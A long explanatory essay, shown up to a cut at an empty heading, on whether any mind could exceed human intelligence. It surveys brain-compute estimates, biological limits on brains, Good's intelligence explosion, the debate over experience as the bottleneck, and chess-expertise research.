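# Whether intelligence can exceed the human brain, and how far experience limits people and machines

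## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of mental tasks. People have it because of the brain, which is about a kilogram and a half of ordinary matter. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether any mind could have much more of it than people do. Some expect that faster hardware, larger brains or better learning methods would produce such a mind. Others think experience sets the limit. In their view, a learner, human or machine, can do only what its observations, teachers, practice and mistakes have prepared it to do, and a better brain would change little. The disagreement matters most for artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers can change a machine's hardware and learning methods far more freely than anyone can change a brain.

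### Three claims about the brain

Writers on the subject often conflate three claims: that the brain shows general intelligence is possible, that the brain sets the upper limit on intelligence, and that experience, rather than the brain, sets that limit. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

The claim about possibility is the safest. The brain is an *existence proof*, an actual case showing that something can exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, points out that blind evolution has already produced human-level general intelligence at least once. People add to the case when they master skills evolution cannot have prepared them for, such as playing the piano or solving linear algebra, two examples from the AI researcher François Chollet. A critic would have to show that human intelligence is not really general, or that it depends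 on something beyond the physical workings of the brain. Chollet (2019) partly makes the first objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he argues that the human intellect suits the tasks people meet and is unfit for most conceivable ones. His argument narrows what the brain proves but does not refute it. Either way, the brain sets only a lower bound on what is possible.

The claim that the human brain marks the highest possible level of intelligence asserts an upper bound, which needs its own argument. One place to look is biology. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether brains built from neurons are approaching a hard limit on how much information they can process. If they are, that would support the claim for animals but leave open what other materials can do. An argument that covers machines has to apply to all minds. The essay *are human brains universal*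 sketches an argument that no mind is strictly more powerful than the human brain if the brain can eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent can learn. But "eventually" sets no limit on how long the learning takes. If a person would need three hundred years to master a subject and a machine could learn it in a week, the machine would be above the human level for every practical purpose, because the person would die before mastering it.

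A mind that outperformed the best people across a broad range of tasks would count as evidence against the human brain being the upper limit of intelligence. So would a useful subject that some machine could learn and no person ever could. Outperforming people at one narrow task is not enough, since a pocket calculator already multiplies long numbers better than anyone. Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

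Yet Chollet is also a leading proponent of the third claim, the *experience argument*, which holds that what a learner can do depends mainly on the experience it has absorbed, whatever its brain or hardware. *Experience* here means everything a learner takes in during its own lifetime or training, including observations, instruction, practice and feedback. Chollet wrote in a 2017 summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that the environment, not the brain, is currently the bottleneck to human intelligence. In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), Bostrom had taken nearly the opposite position, that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilization develops.

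In principle, an experiment could decide between them by giving very different learners the same experience. The experience argument would gain support if they ended up about equally capable, and lose support if one became far more capable than the rest. Showing that a mind fails to develop without experience is not enough, because experience can be necessary without being what limits intelligence. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this point with the part of the brain that handles vision. It develops badly in an animal that never sees light, but nobody concludes that the light contains all the machinery of sight.

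Experience could limit intelligence without capping it at the human level, if machines can obtain much more experience than people can, or more useful experience. Anyone who uses the experience argument against the possibility of superhuman machines therefore has to defend both the claim that experience is the limit and the claim that machines won't get enough useful experience to surpass people.

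### Above the average person, the best person, or everyone

"Above-average intelligence" causes a good deal of confusion because it can mean exceeding the average person, the most gifted individual, or humanity collectively. For example, the average person speaks one or two languages, a gifted polyglot perhaps a few dozen, and humanity as a whole about seven thousand. A program fluent in two hundred would know far more languages than any individual, but far fewer than all people together.

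Many people are better than average in any given subject, so most discussions of superhuman intelligence use the best person as the standard. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most capable people in nearly every area, from original work in science to good judgment and dealing with others. This standard is demanding because the best chemist and the best diplomat are different people. A machine that only equaled the best person in each field would already be more capable overall than any individual. Other definitions are vaguer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks, but doesn't specify whose performance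 counts.

The highest bar is what all people achieve together. Companies and scientific communities do things that no individual can, but Bostrom does not call them superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Chollet also distinguishes individuals from groups. People who pool their work over time or use external tools can solve some problems that an unaided individual cannot, though Chollet considers the gain incremental. The distinction matters for the argument about experience because humanity's experience comes from billions of lifetimes rather than one, and people have written a fair amount of it down.

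### Faster, more numerous, better

A mind could exceed a human one in several ways, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation, a working copy of a brain in software, that runs at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. Speed helps most when the information needed is already available. If the thesis required a week-long laboratory experiment, the emulation would wait for what felt like about 190 years.

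EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a *collective superintelligence* as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A thousand translators can translate an encyclopedia in roughly a thousandth of the time one would need, because the work divides cleanly. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a task that doesn't, which is finding one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one would. The guide concludes that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well as a group at anything the group can do. That seems too strong where experience has to come from the outside world, because a single fast mind with one laboratory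 cannot watch a thousand different experiments in the same week, as a thousand minds can.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks better. Chollet observes that humans are excellent at packing flat shapes together, much worse with solid ones, and effectively unable to do it in four or more dimensions. A mind that handled four-dimensional shapes as easily as people handle jigsaw pieces would have a quality advantage. A person given more time or more colleagues could work out some of the same answers with algebra, but still could not picture them. Quality is the hardest of these advantages to measure because, unlike speed, it has no obvious unit.

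### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The word "intelligence" is also ambiguous. It can mean skill at many tasks or efficiency at acquiring new skills. Chollet prefers the second sense, which he has formally defined, because a developer can make a machine skilled just by giving it enough data or built-in knowledge.

Suppose two programs learn a card game that is new to both. The first plays 100,000 rounds and then wins 70 percent of its games against a fixed opponent. The second plays 100 rounds and wins 60 percent. The first is more intelligent if intelligence means skill, but the second almost certainly is if it means efficiency, because it came within 10 percentage points of the first with a thousandth of the practice. If the rules then change so that low cards beat high ones, and each program plays another 100 rounds, the second may well be winning 60 percent again while the first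 could be losing badly. In an extreme case, the first program might be just a huge table of situations it has met and the move that worked in each. Chollet notes that such a table, with unlimited data to fill it, could master any video game but would be useless outside it.

The comparison is fair only if both programs started with the same built-in knowledge. If the second program's designer wrote good strategy into it, some of its apparent efficiency is due to the designer. A learner's *prior* is what it brings to a task before any experience of it, such as inherited brain structure or built-in assumptions.

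MIRI's reply to Chollet uses coin tosses to show how much a prior can matter. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple learning rule, assumes that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the outset. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). This gives one half before any toss, five sixths after four heads and no tails, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the tosses instead keep repeating the sequence heads, tails, tails, the rule's probability for heads settles at one third, however long the tosses continue. A person notices the pattern and soon predicts every toss with near certainty. Both have had the same experience, but only the person started out able to consider that order might matter. With a fair coin, no learner will do better in the long run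 than giving heads a probability of one half, because the tosses contain no pattern.

The experience argument can therefore be put as a claim about efficiency. Both sides agree that more experience tends to produce more skill. They disagree about whether some learner could draw far more from the same experience than people do, as a person does compared with Laplace's rule, or whether people already extract most of what is there and the rest is as unpredictable as a fair coin's tosses. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it.

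### How machines learn

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, programs loosely inspired by the brain and made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, combines them and passes on a result. In a network for recognizing images, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole faces. Each connection between units has a strength, and these strengths, together with some other adjustable numbers, are the network's *parameters*. Engineers set the parameters by *training* the network rather than by hand. The network produces an output for an example, then an algorithm measures the error and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it. This process repeats very many times. The network's design before training is part of its prior, and the examples are its experience. It needs both, just as a brain, according to Bostrom, needs an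 adequate initial structure and rich sensory input.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, train first on text split into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published for lawmakers by the USCC, a US congressional commission, gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may process as "un", "believe" and "able". During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and each prediction is compared with the actual token to measure the error. Developers measure a model's size in parameters and the amount of text it trains on in tokens.

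In *reinforcement learning*, the learner tries something and receives a reward if the result is good, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The reward can come from people who judge the outputs or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is correct. No one has to supply a model answer to copy. The learner's own attempts become part of its experience, so this method is important to the question of whether a machine's supply of experience can run out.

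*Sample efficiency* describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, which makes it useful for comparing people and machines. The paper *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has encountered between 100 million and 1 billion words by age 13, a small fraction of what a modern language model is trained on. By that count, the child is far more sample-efficient with language. However, the count leaves out what the child saw, touched and did in those years, and it doesn't account for the brain the child was born with.

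## The brain as proof of possibility, and what faster hardware would add, from 1948

The mathematician Alan Turing made an early case for thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He drew much of his evidence from the human body. Engineers could already imitate the ear with a microphone and the eye with a television camera, and electrical circuits could reproduce the behavior of nerves. If nothing prevented engineers from copying a person piece by piece, the remaining questions were the practical ones of how much machinery a mind needs, how fast it has to run, and how to program it. Researchers have since roughly estimated the size and speed required, but programming has been harder, as Turing expected.

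### The child machine

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) reported estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranging from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favored the lower estimates and thought that most of the capacity held visual impressions. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to pass for a person in a typed conversation, the test he called the imitation game. By his count, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that many. He was even less worried about speed, because the working parts of computers were already about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

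The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing wanted a quicker method, because at his own rate of about 1,000 digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to produce about 10⁹ digits, even if they discarded nothing.

Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He hoped that the initial state, the mind's prior, was small enough for a programmer to write by hand, like a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He also considered the opposite design, a child machine with a complete system of logic built in. Only experiment could decide between them. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's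 judgment in place of natural selection, and expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

As a first approximation, Turing assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child, even though its parts were a thousand times faster. Rewards and punishments alone would be a slow way to teach, because the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child taught a poem this way would have to guess the text and receive a blow for every wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted a separate channel through which the teacher could give instructions in a language. He thought the senses mattered less, since Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, had shown that education needs only some form of two-way communication between teacher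 and pupil.

Turing also asked whether a mind can produce more than its teachers put in. He compared minds to a pile of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, but above a critical size the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply, while a few are supercritical and turn one idea into a whole theory. If machines can be supercritical too, the amount of experience they receive is a poor guide to how far they will get. Turing did not claim to have shown that they can, and he called the comparison a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

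### Neurons, vacuum tubes and the ultraintelligent machine

The mathematician John von Neumann compared brains and computers in a posthumous book published in 1958. He wrote that a neuron needs roughly a hundredth of a second to respond and recover. The vacuum tubes and transistors of the day needed between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, making them 10⁴ to 10⁵ times faster. But he estimated that neurons were better by a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in both size and energy use. The brain fits about 10¹⁰ neurons into a liter and runs on about 10 watts, or a billionth of a watt per neuron, while a single transistor used about a tenth of a watt. Dividing the neuron's advantage in size and energy use by the electronics' advantage in speed, he concluded that the brain could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as electronics of the same volume or power.

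The comparison explained why the two kinds of machine work so differently. A machine with many slow parts works best by doing many things at once, while one with fewer, faster parts works best by doing a few things in quick succession. Von Neumann warned that the two approaches are not interchangeable. Some steps need the results of earlier steps, so extra parts cannot do them all at once. Running a parallel process one step at a time takes more memory, because the machine has to store intermediate results.

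The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the best-known early argument that machines would surpass human intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

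Good was answering people such as the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence when people could make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only average intelligence would be a poor investment, but he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the budget would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation to support this. Someone who accepts the experience argument would expect twice the hardware with the same education to add very little.

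Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate a million times the brain's, but he still thought that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", because the human cortex has billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections, all working at the same time. He was not certain, since a computer built from reliable parts might need fewer operations than a brain built from unreliable ones. He also expected the machine to learn from experience, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child. He thought computers already had enough storage, since by his estimate a person learns at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and the computers of the 1960s could hold that many. He was more impressed by how quickly people recall the right statement.

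### Counting the brain's operations

Pulse rates and neuron counts don't combine into a single measure of computing power, so later writers tried to express the brain's *compute*, the amount of calculation it does, in operations per second. Most now use floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

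The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. Moravec (1998) estimates in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or 10⁹, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

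The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is the weak one. Moravec's chapter also gives the retina about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion, which is only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neuron count would therefore give 10¹², a hundredth of his answer. Moravec had used neuron counts in an earlier calculation, described in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and arrived at 10¹³.

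A more common method counts signals between neurons. It multiplies the number of neurons by the number of synapses (the contact points through which a neuron passes signals to others) and by the average firing rate, and treats each signal that crosses a synapse as one operation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, quotes a version from the physicist Max Tegmark:

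10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections per neuron × 1 firing per second = 10¹⁵ operations per second

Bostrom did a similar calculation in 1998 and got about 10¹⁷. He assumed half as many connections but a firing rate of 100 per second, and counted five bits for each signal. Published estimates of this type run from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and Carlsmith thinks many use firing rates that are too high. Even if the estimates agreed, they would not confirm one another, because they all depend on the same assumption about what counts as an operation.

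That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A neuron's branches may do calculations of their own before the cell fires, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal for this, which raised his upper estimate to 10¹⁹. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at many levels of detail. Their estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ for a model of individual molecules. Intelligence almost certainly doesn't depend on molecular detail, just as a useful weather forecast doesn't have to track every molecule of air, but nobody knows exactly how much detail a simulation can leave out.

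Carlsmith reviewed these estimates for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He considers 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s a plausible range for models of the brain's mechanisms. He gives less weight to estimates like Moravec's because the retina may not be typical of the brain. The brain's energy use provides a rough upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at that minimum the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at room temperature. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than such a limit allows. He also cites, without having checked it, an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s that the research group AI Impacts based on communication within the brain.

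Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, and less than 10 percent likely that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. These estimates are his own judgment, and he points out that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

A modern AI chip's computing capacity looks large compared with these figures. NVIDIA says a data center with 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips has a capacity of 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That is 4 × 10¹⁵ per chip, which matches the figure Wccftech lists. With less precise 4-bit numbers, which are often enough for running a trained network, each chip reaches 5 × 10¹⁶. The table shows how many chips would match the brain under different estimates.

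| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Rubin chips, 16-bit numbers | Rubin chips, 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's plausible range) | 1/400 | 1/5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (more likely than not enough) | 1/4 | 1/50 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the plausible range) | 25 | 2 |
| 10²¹ (less than 10% likely to fall short) | 250,000 | 20,000 |

The 2020 chip Carlsmith uses as an example ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of his central estimate for the brain. A Rubin chip reaches four times that estimate, even with 16-bit numbers. These are peak rates, and real programs spend much of their time moving data. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, assumes 10¹² operations per joule for realistic workloads. At that efficiency, a chip drawing about 2,000 watts would run at about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, still twice Carlsmith's estimate.

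The brain uses about a hundredth of the chip's power. Sharma concludes that it is still between 30 and 3,000 times more efficient. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the brain performs at least 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the low end of Carlsmith's range, the brain would perform 5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, fewer than the chip.

### Operations without an algorithm

At 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a person's first thirty years, or about 950 million seconds. NVIDIA's 40,000-chip data center could do as many in about 100 minutes at its peak 16-bit rate. If it spent that time multiplying random numbers, it would not become more intelligent. An operation count measures how much calculation a machine does, but does not specify which calculations to do, in what order or on what data.

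Carlsmith compares his project to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for someone who has the design, though a better engineer might have used half as many. Similarly, he estimates how much compute would be enough for intelligence with the right software, and the minimum could be lower.

The inherited part of the mind's software may be fairly short, as Turing hoped. Moravec noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one, though an insect's genome is big enough to specify a nervous system of a hundred thousand neurons in detail. So the human brain must consist largely of repeated structures that learning then shapes. A few billion bits is close to the 10⁹ digits that Turing thought a whole adult mind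 would need for the imitation game, and the genome has to specify the rest of the body too. But a short program can be very hard to find, and the developing body in which cells read the genome also contributes a great deal.

Compute does help with the search, because training a network produces software that no one knows how to write by hand. Training takes much more computation than running the trained network. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Cheaper hardware lets researchers train larger networks and try more designs, which is Turing's experiment with child machines on a much larger scale. But training also needs data, so the argument about experience still applies once hardware matches the brain.

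A chip that performs enough operations to match the brain may still have too little memory. Moravec estimated the brain's memory at 10¹⁴ bytes, allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses. According to Tom's Hardware, a Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so storing that much would take about 350 chips, although a quarter of a chip would supply enough operations at Carlsmith's central figure. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its connections, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every step.

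### Limits that belong to biology

Whichever estimate of the brain's capacity is right, many of the brain's limits come from having to grow inside a body and live on food.

Energy is the plainest of them. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that the human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the calories a person burns at rest, and 65 percent in newborns. Communication between neurons accounts for four fifths of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Computers aren't limited to the energy a body can supply. A single Rubin chip draws as much power as a hundred brains, and the data center above runs on 100 megawatts, enough for five million brains.

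Signals in the brain are slow, and speeding them up takes a lot of energy. They travel along axons, the long fibers that connect neurons, and thicker axons carry them faster. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises the speed by only about 40 percent, so doubling the speed takes about four times the width and energy. Thicker axons also push neurons farther apart, so signals have farther to travel. If the bundle of axons joining the two halves of the brain grew enough to keep a larger brain equally well connected, with no extra delay, it would push the halves apart until the gain disappeared. In real animals, larger brains have fewer direct connections between distant regions, and wiring fills more of their volume.

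Shrinking the parts doesn't solve this either. Neurons produce their electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny valves that random heat can open or shut. A neuron needs many of them so that the errors average out. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometers. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already fire accidentally about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. Computer chips face a similar trade-off between size, noise and energy, but engineers can change materials or start again with a new design, while evolution can only modify what already exists. The neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert, quoted in Scientific American's earlier version of the article, likened this to building a battleship out of modified airplane parts.

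Birth and growth also limit the human brain, while nothing comparable restricts the size of a data center. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which walking upright has kept narrow. The brain also assembles itself through a long sequence of chemical signals between cells, and a mutation that changed the basic plan would probably disrupt the rest of the sequence.

### Whether larger brains had stopped paying off

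Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. Good remarked that, by one estimate of his time, whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and he joked that some of them might be ultraintelligent. Cows are no smarter than mice, though their brains are more than 100 times as large.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel explains part of the puzzle by counting neurons instead of weighing brains. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with twice the mass has only 60 percent more neurons. In primates, most neurons stay small. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. Her count for people, as reported in Scientific American, is 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms of brain. A rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have 20 to 40 billion.

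By these numbers, people have the brain of a very large primate, with two to four times the neurons of the other great apes. Herculano-Houzel thinks food limited the size of the apes' brains, since some apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding enough to eat. Cooking lets people get more calories from the same food. Our ancestors began using fire around 1.5 million years ago, and she links cooking to the growth from perhaps 40 billion neurons in *Homo habilis* to 60 billion in *Homo erectus* and eventually to 86 billion. If she is right, cooking removed one of the limits on the brain. The counts don't show how much of the gap in intelligence between people and apes comes from the extra neurons, because people also grow up with language and teachers.

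Comparing people with one another avoids some of that difficulty. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average. The true correlation may be lower, because the team found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished. The correlation also does not show that larger brains cause higher scores, because other factors, such as childhood nutrition, could affect both.

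How well the brain is connected also seems to affect intelligence. Emiliano Santarnecchi's team found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In a separate study of only 29 people, Edward Bullmore's team found that those with more direct and faster connections had better working memory. Both results support the view that hardware affects intelligence, and suggest that the gain from adding neurons depends on how well the brain can connect them.

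Several researchers think human brains already have most of the benefits that greater size could bring. In *Design Principles of the Human Brain*, the neuroscientist Michel Hofman (2012) argued that processing power would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimeters, two to three times that of a modern human brain, and that a larger brain would be less efficient. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian and Laughlin both expect diminishing returns from adding neurons, though Laughlin told Scientific American that he doubts there is a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. Taken literally, Hofman's figure implies that even brains made of neurons could have considerably more processing power than ours.

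Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, read the evolutionary record differently in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Brains in the human lineage kept growing for millions of years, although each increase required more energy and made birth more dangerous. Natural selection would not have favored that growth unless each step had brought a benefit that outweighed these drawbacks. The result was a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, in a species that farms, writes and has been to the Moon. To Yudkowsky, this did not look like steeply diminishing returns. He added that better mental "software" makes extra hardware more valuable, so improvements in one may have kept the other worthwhile.

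The two sides are partly measuring different things. Hofman and Laughlin study how much an additional neuron adds to a brain's processing, while Yudkowsky infers from selection how much a somewhat better mind helped its owner survive and reproduce. Processing power could have risen more and more slowly while the benefit of each small gain still outweighed the extra food and risk it required. Yudkowsky's inference is also better evidence about past gains in intelligence than about the next one. A species' brain should stop growing when the food and risk that another gram requires outweigh its benefit to survival and reproduction, whether or not that gram would make the animal smarter. The present size of the human brain is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling on intelligence, and even weaker evidence of one for a machine with a different power supply.

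### What a thousandfold speedup would buy

Suppose that engineers had the right software and could run a mind like a human one a thousand times faster. That is Turing's old ratio of machine parts to nerve cells, and well below von Neumann's or Good's. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. What became known as Amdahl's law puts this in a formula:

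S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

Suppose a ten-year research project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments. With p = 0.5 and s = 1,000, S is 1.998. The five years of thinking shrink to less than two days, but the five years of waiting remain, so the project takes about half as long. If thinking takes up 90 percent of the time, S is 9.91 and the project takes a year and a few days. Making the thinker a million times faster instead of a thousand barely changes either result, because S can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 2 when p = 0.5 and 10 when p = 0.9.

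This is the best quantitative support for the view that faster hardware adds little. It applies fully to a drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years, but hardly at all to pure mathematics, where p is close to 1 and a thinker a thousand times faster could finish almost a thousand times sooner. Most sciences fall somewhere in between.

The law also assumes a fixed amount of waiting, but a fast thinker could start other projects while it waits. The ten-year project, half thinking and half waiting, needs less than two days of its attention, so in five years it could do the thinking for about a thousand such projects if it had a thousand laboratories to run the experiments. Each project would still take five years. The number of laboratories would limit its experience and therefore its total output, but money could buy more of them.

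A fast thinker might also need fewer experiments. In a week it could do about 19 years of human planning. If that planning showed that half the experiments were unnecessary, the waiting would fall from five years to two and a half, and the project would run nearly four times as fast as at human speed, instead of twice as fast. How often this would work is uncertain. Planning cannot reveal the result of an experiment when existing knowledge does not constrain the outcome. But people rarely get everything they could from the results they have, and faster hardware speeds up the work of drawing out further consequences. Turing warned in 1950 against assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were particularly prone to this fallacy, and that it led them to undervalue working out consequences.

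Faster hardware would do less to shorten an education by human teachers. Suppose that Turing's child machine needed twenty years of schooling and spent 90 percent of them listening to people and watching the world at its ordinary pace. A mind a thousand times faster would still need about eighteen years. But only one machine would have to go through this schooling. Moravec observed that animals learn individually, whereas engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another. The speech-recognition programs of 1998 had taken months or years to train, and every customer received a copy of the trained program.

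## How much experience a person can take in, measured since 1973

How long an education takes depends on how much the pupil can absorb in a day. Psychologists began measuring this in the early 1970s. Many used chess, where ratings measure each player's skill and a position is easy to record exactly.

### The patterns in a chess master's memory

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters examined about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead. The masters chose better moves to consider, and they could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

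In *Perception in Chess*, the psychologists Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who then set up what they remembered on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. With pieces scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

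Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered more because he recognized familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, not because he had a better memory in general. A master sees a king behind three pawns as a single chunk, while a beginner sees four pieces. If everyone's short-term memory holds about five chunks, a master whose chunks contain four or five pieces can remember 20 or more.

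The original experiment tested only one master, but Fernand Gobet and Simon later repeated it in *Expert Chess Memory* and got similar results, except that their masters used even larger chunks. Experts also remember random boards somewhat better than novices, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. That fits the theory, since someone who knows thousands of patterns will find a few of them on a random board by chance.

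Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words a college graduate knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought the number was much lower, because a player might store a pattern once and recognize it in either color and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this by flipping positions from left to right. Flipping preserves every attack and defense but moves the pieces to unfamiliar squares, so it should not affect recall if Holding was right. A program that had learned its patterns from grandmaster games recalled 65 percent of the pieces in normal positions and 53 percent in flipped ones. Human players also did worse on flipped positions. Players therefore seem to store patterns together with their locations, which supports the larger estimate.

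The program's recall rose with the logarithm of the number of patterns it had stored. Going from 30,000 patterns to 60,000 raised recall only about as much as going from 5,000 to 10,000, so each equal improvement took more experience than the last.

Simon and Chase guessed that a master has spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions. That works out at one to five new patterns an hour. They knew of nobody who had become a grandmaster in much less than ten years. Chang and Lane point out in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master* (2018) that Simon and Chase did not deny that talent also matters.

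People also need very different amounts of practice to reach the same level. In survey data described in *The Cognitive Psychology of Chess*, players took 11,000 hours on average to reach a rating of 2200, which is about master strength. One player needed around 3,000 hours and another more than 23,000. If hours of experience alone determined a player's level, the two should have needed about the same number. Better coaching or an earlier start may explain part of the gap.

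### How much of skill is practice

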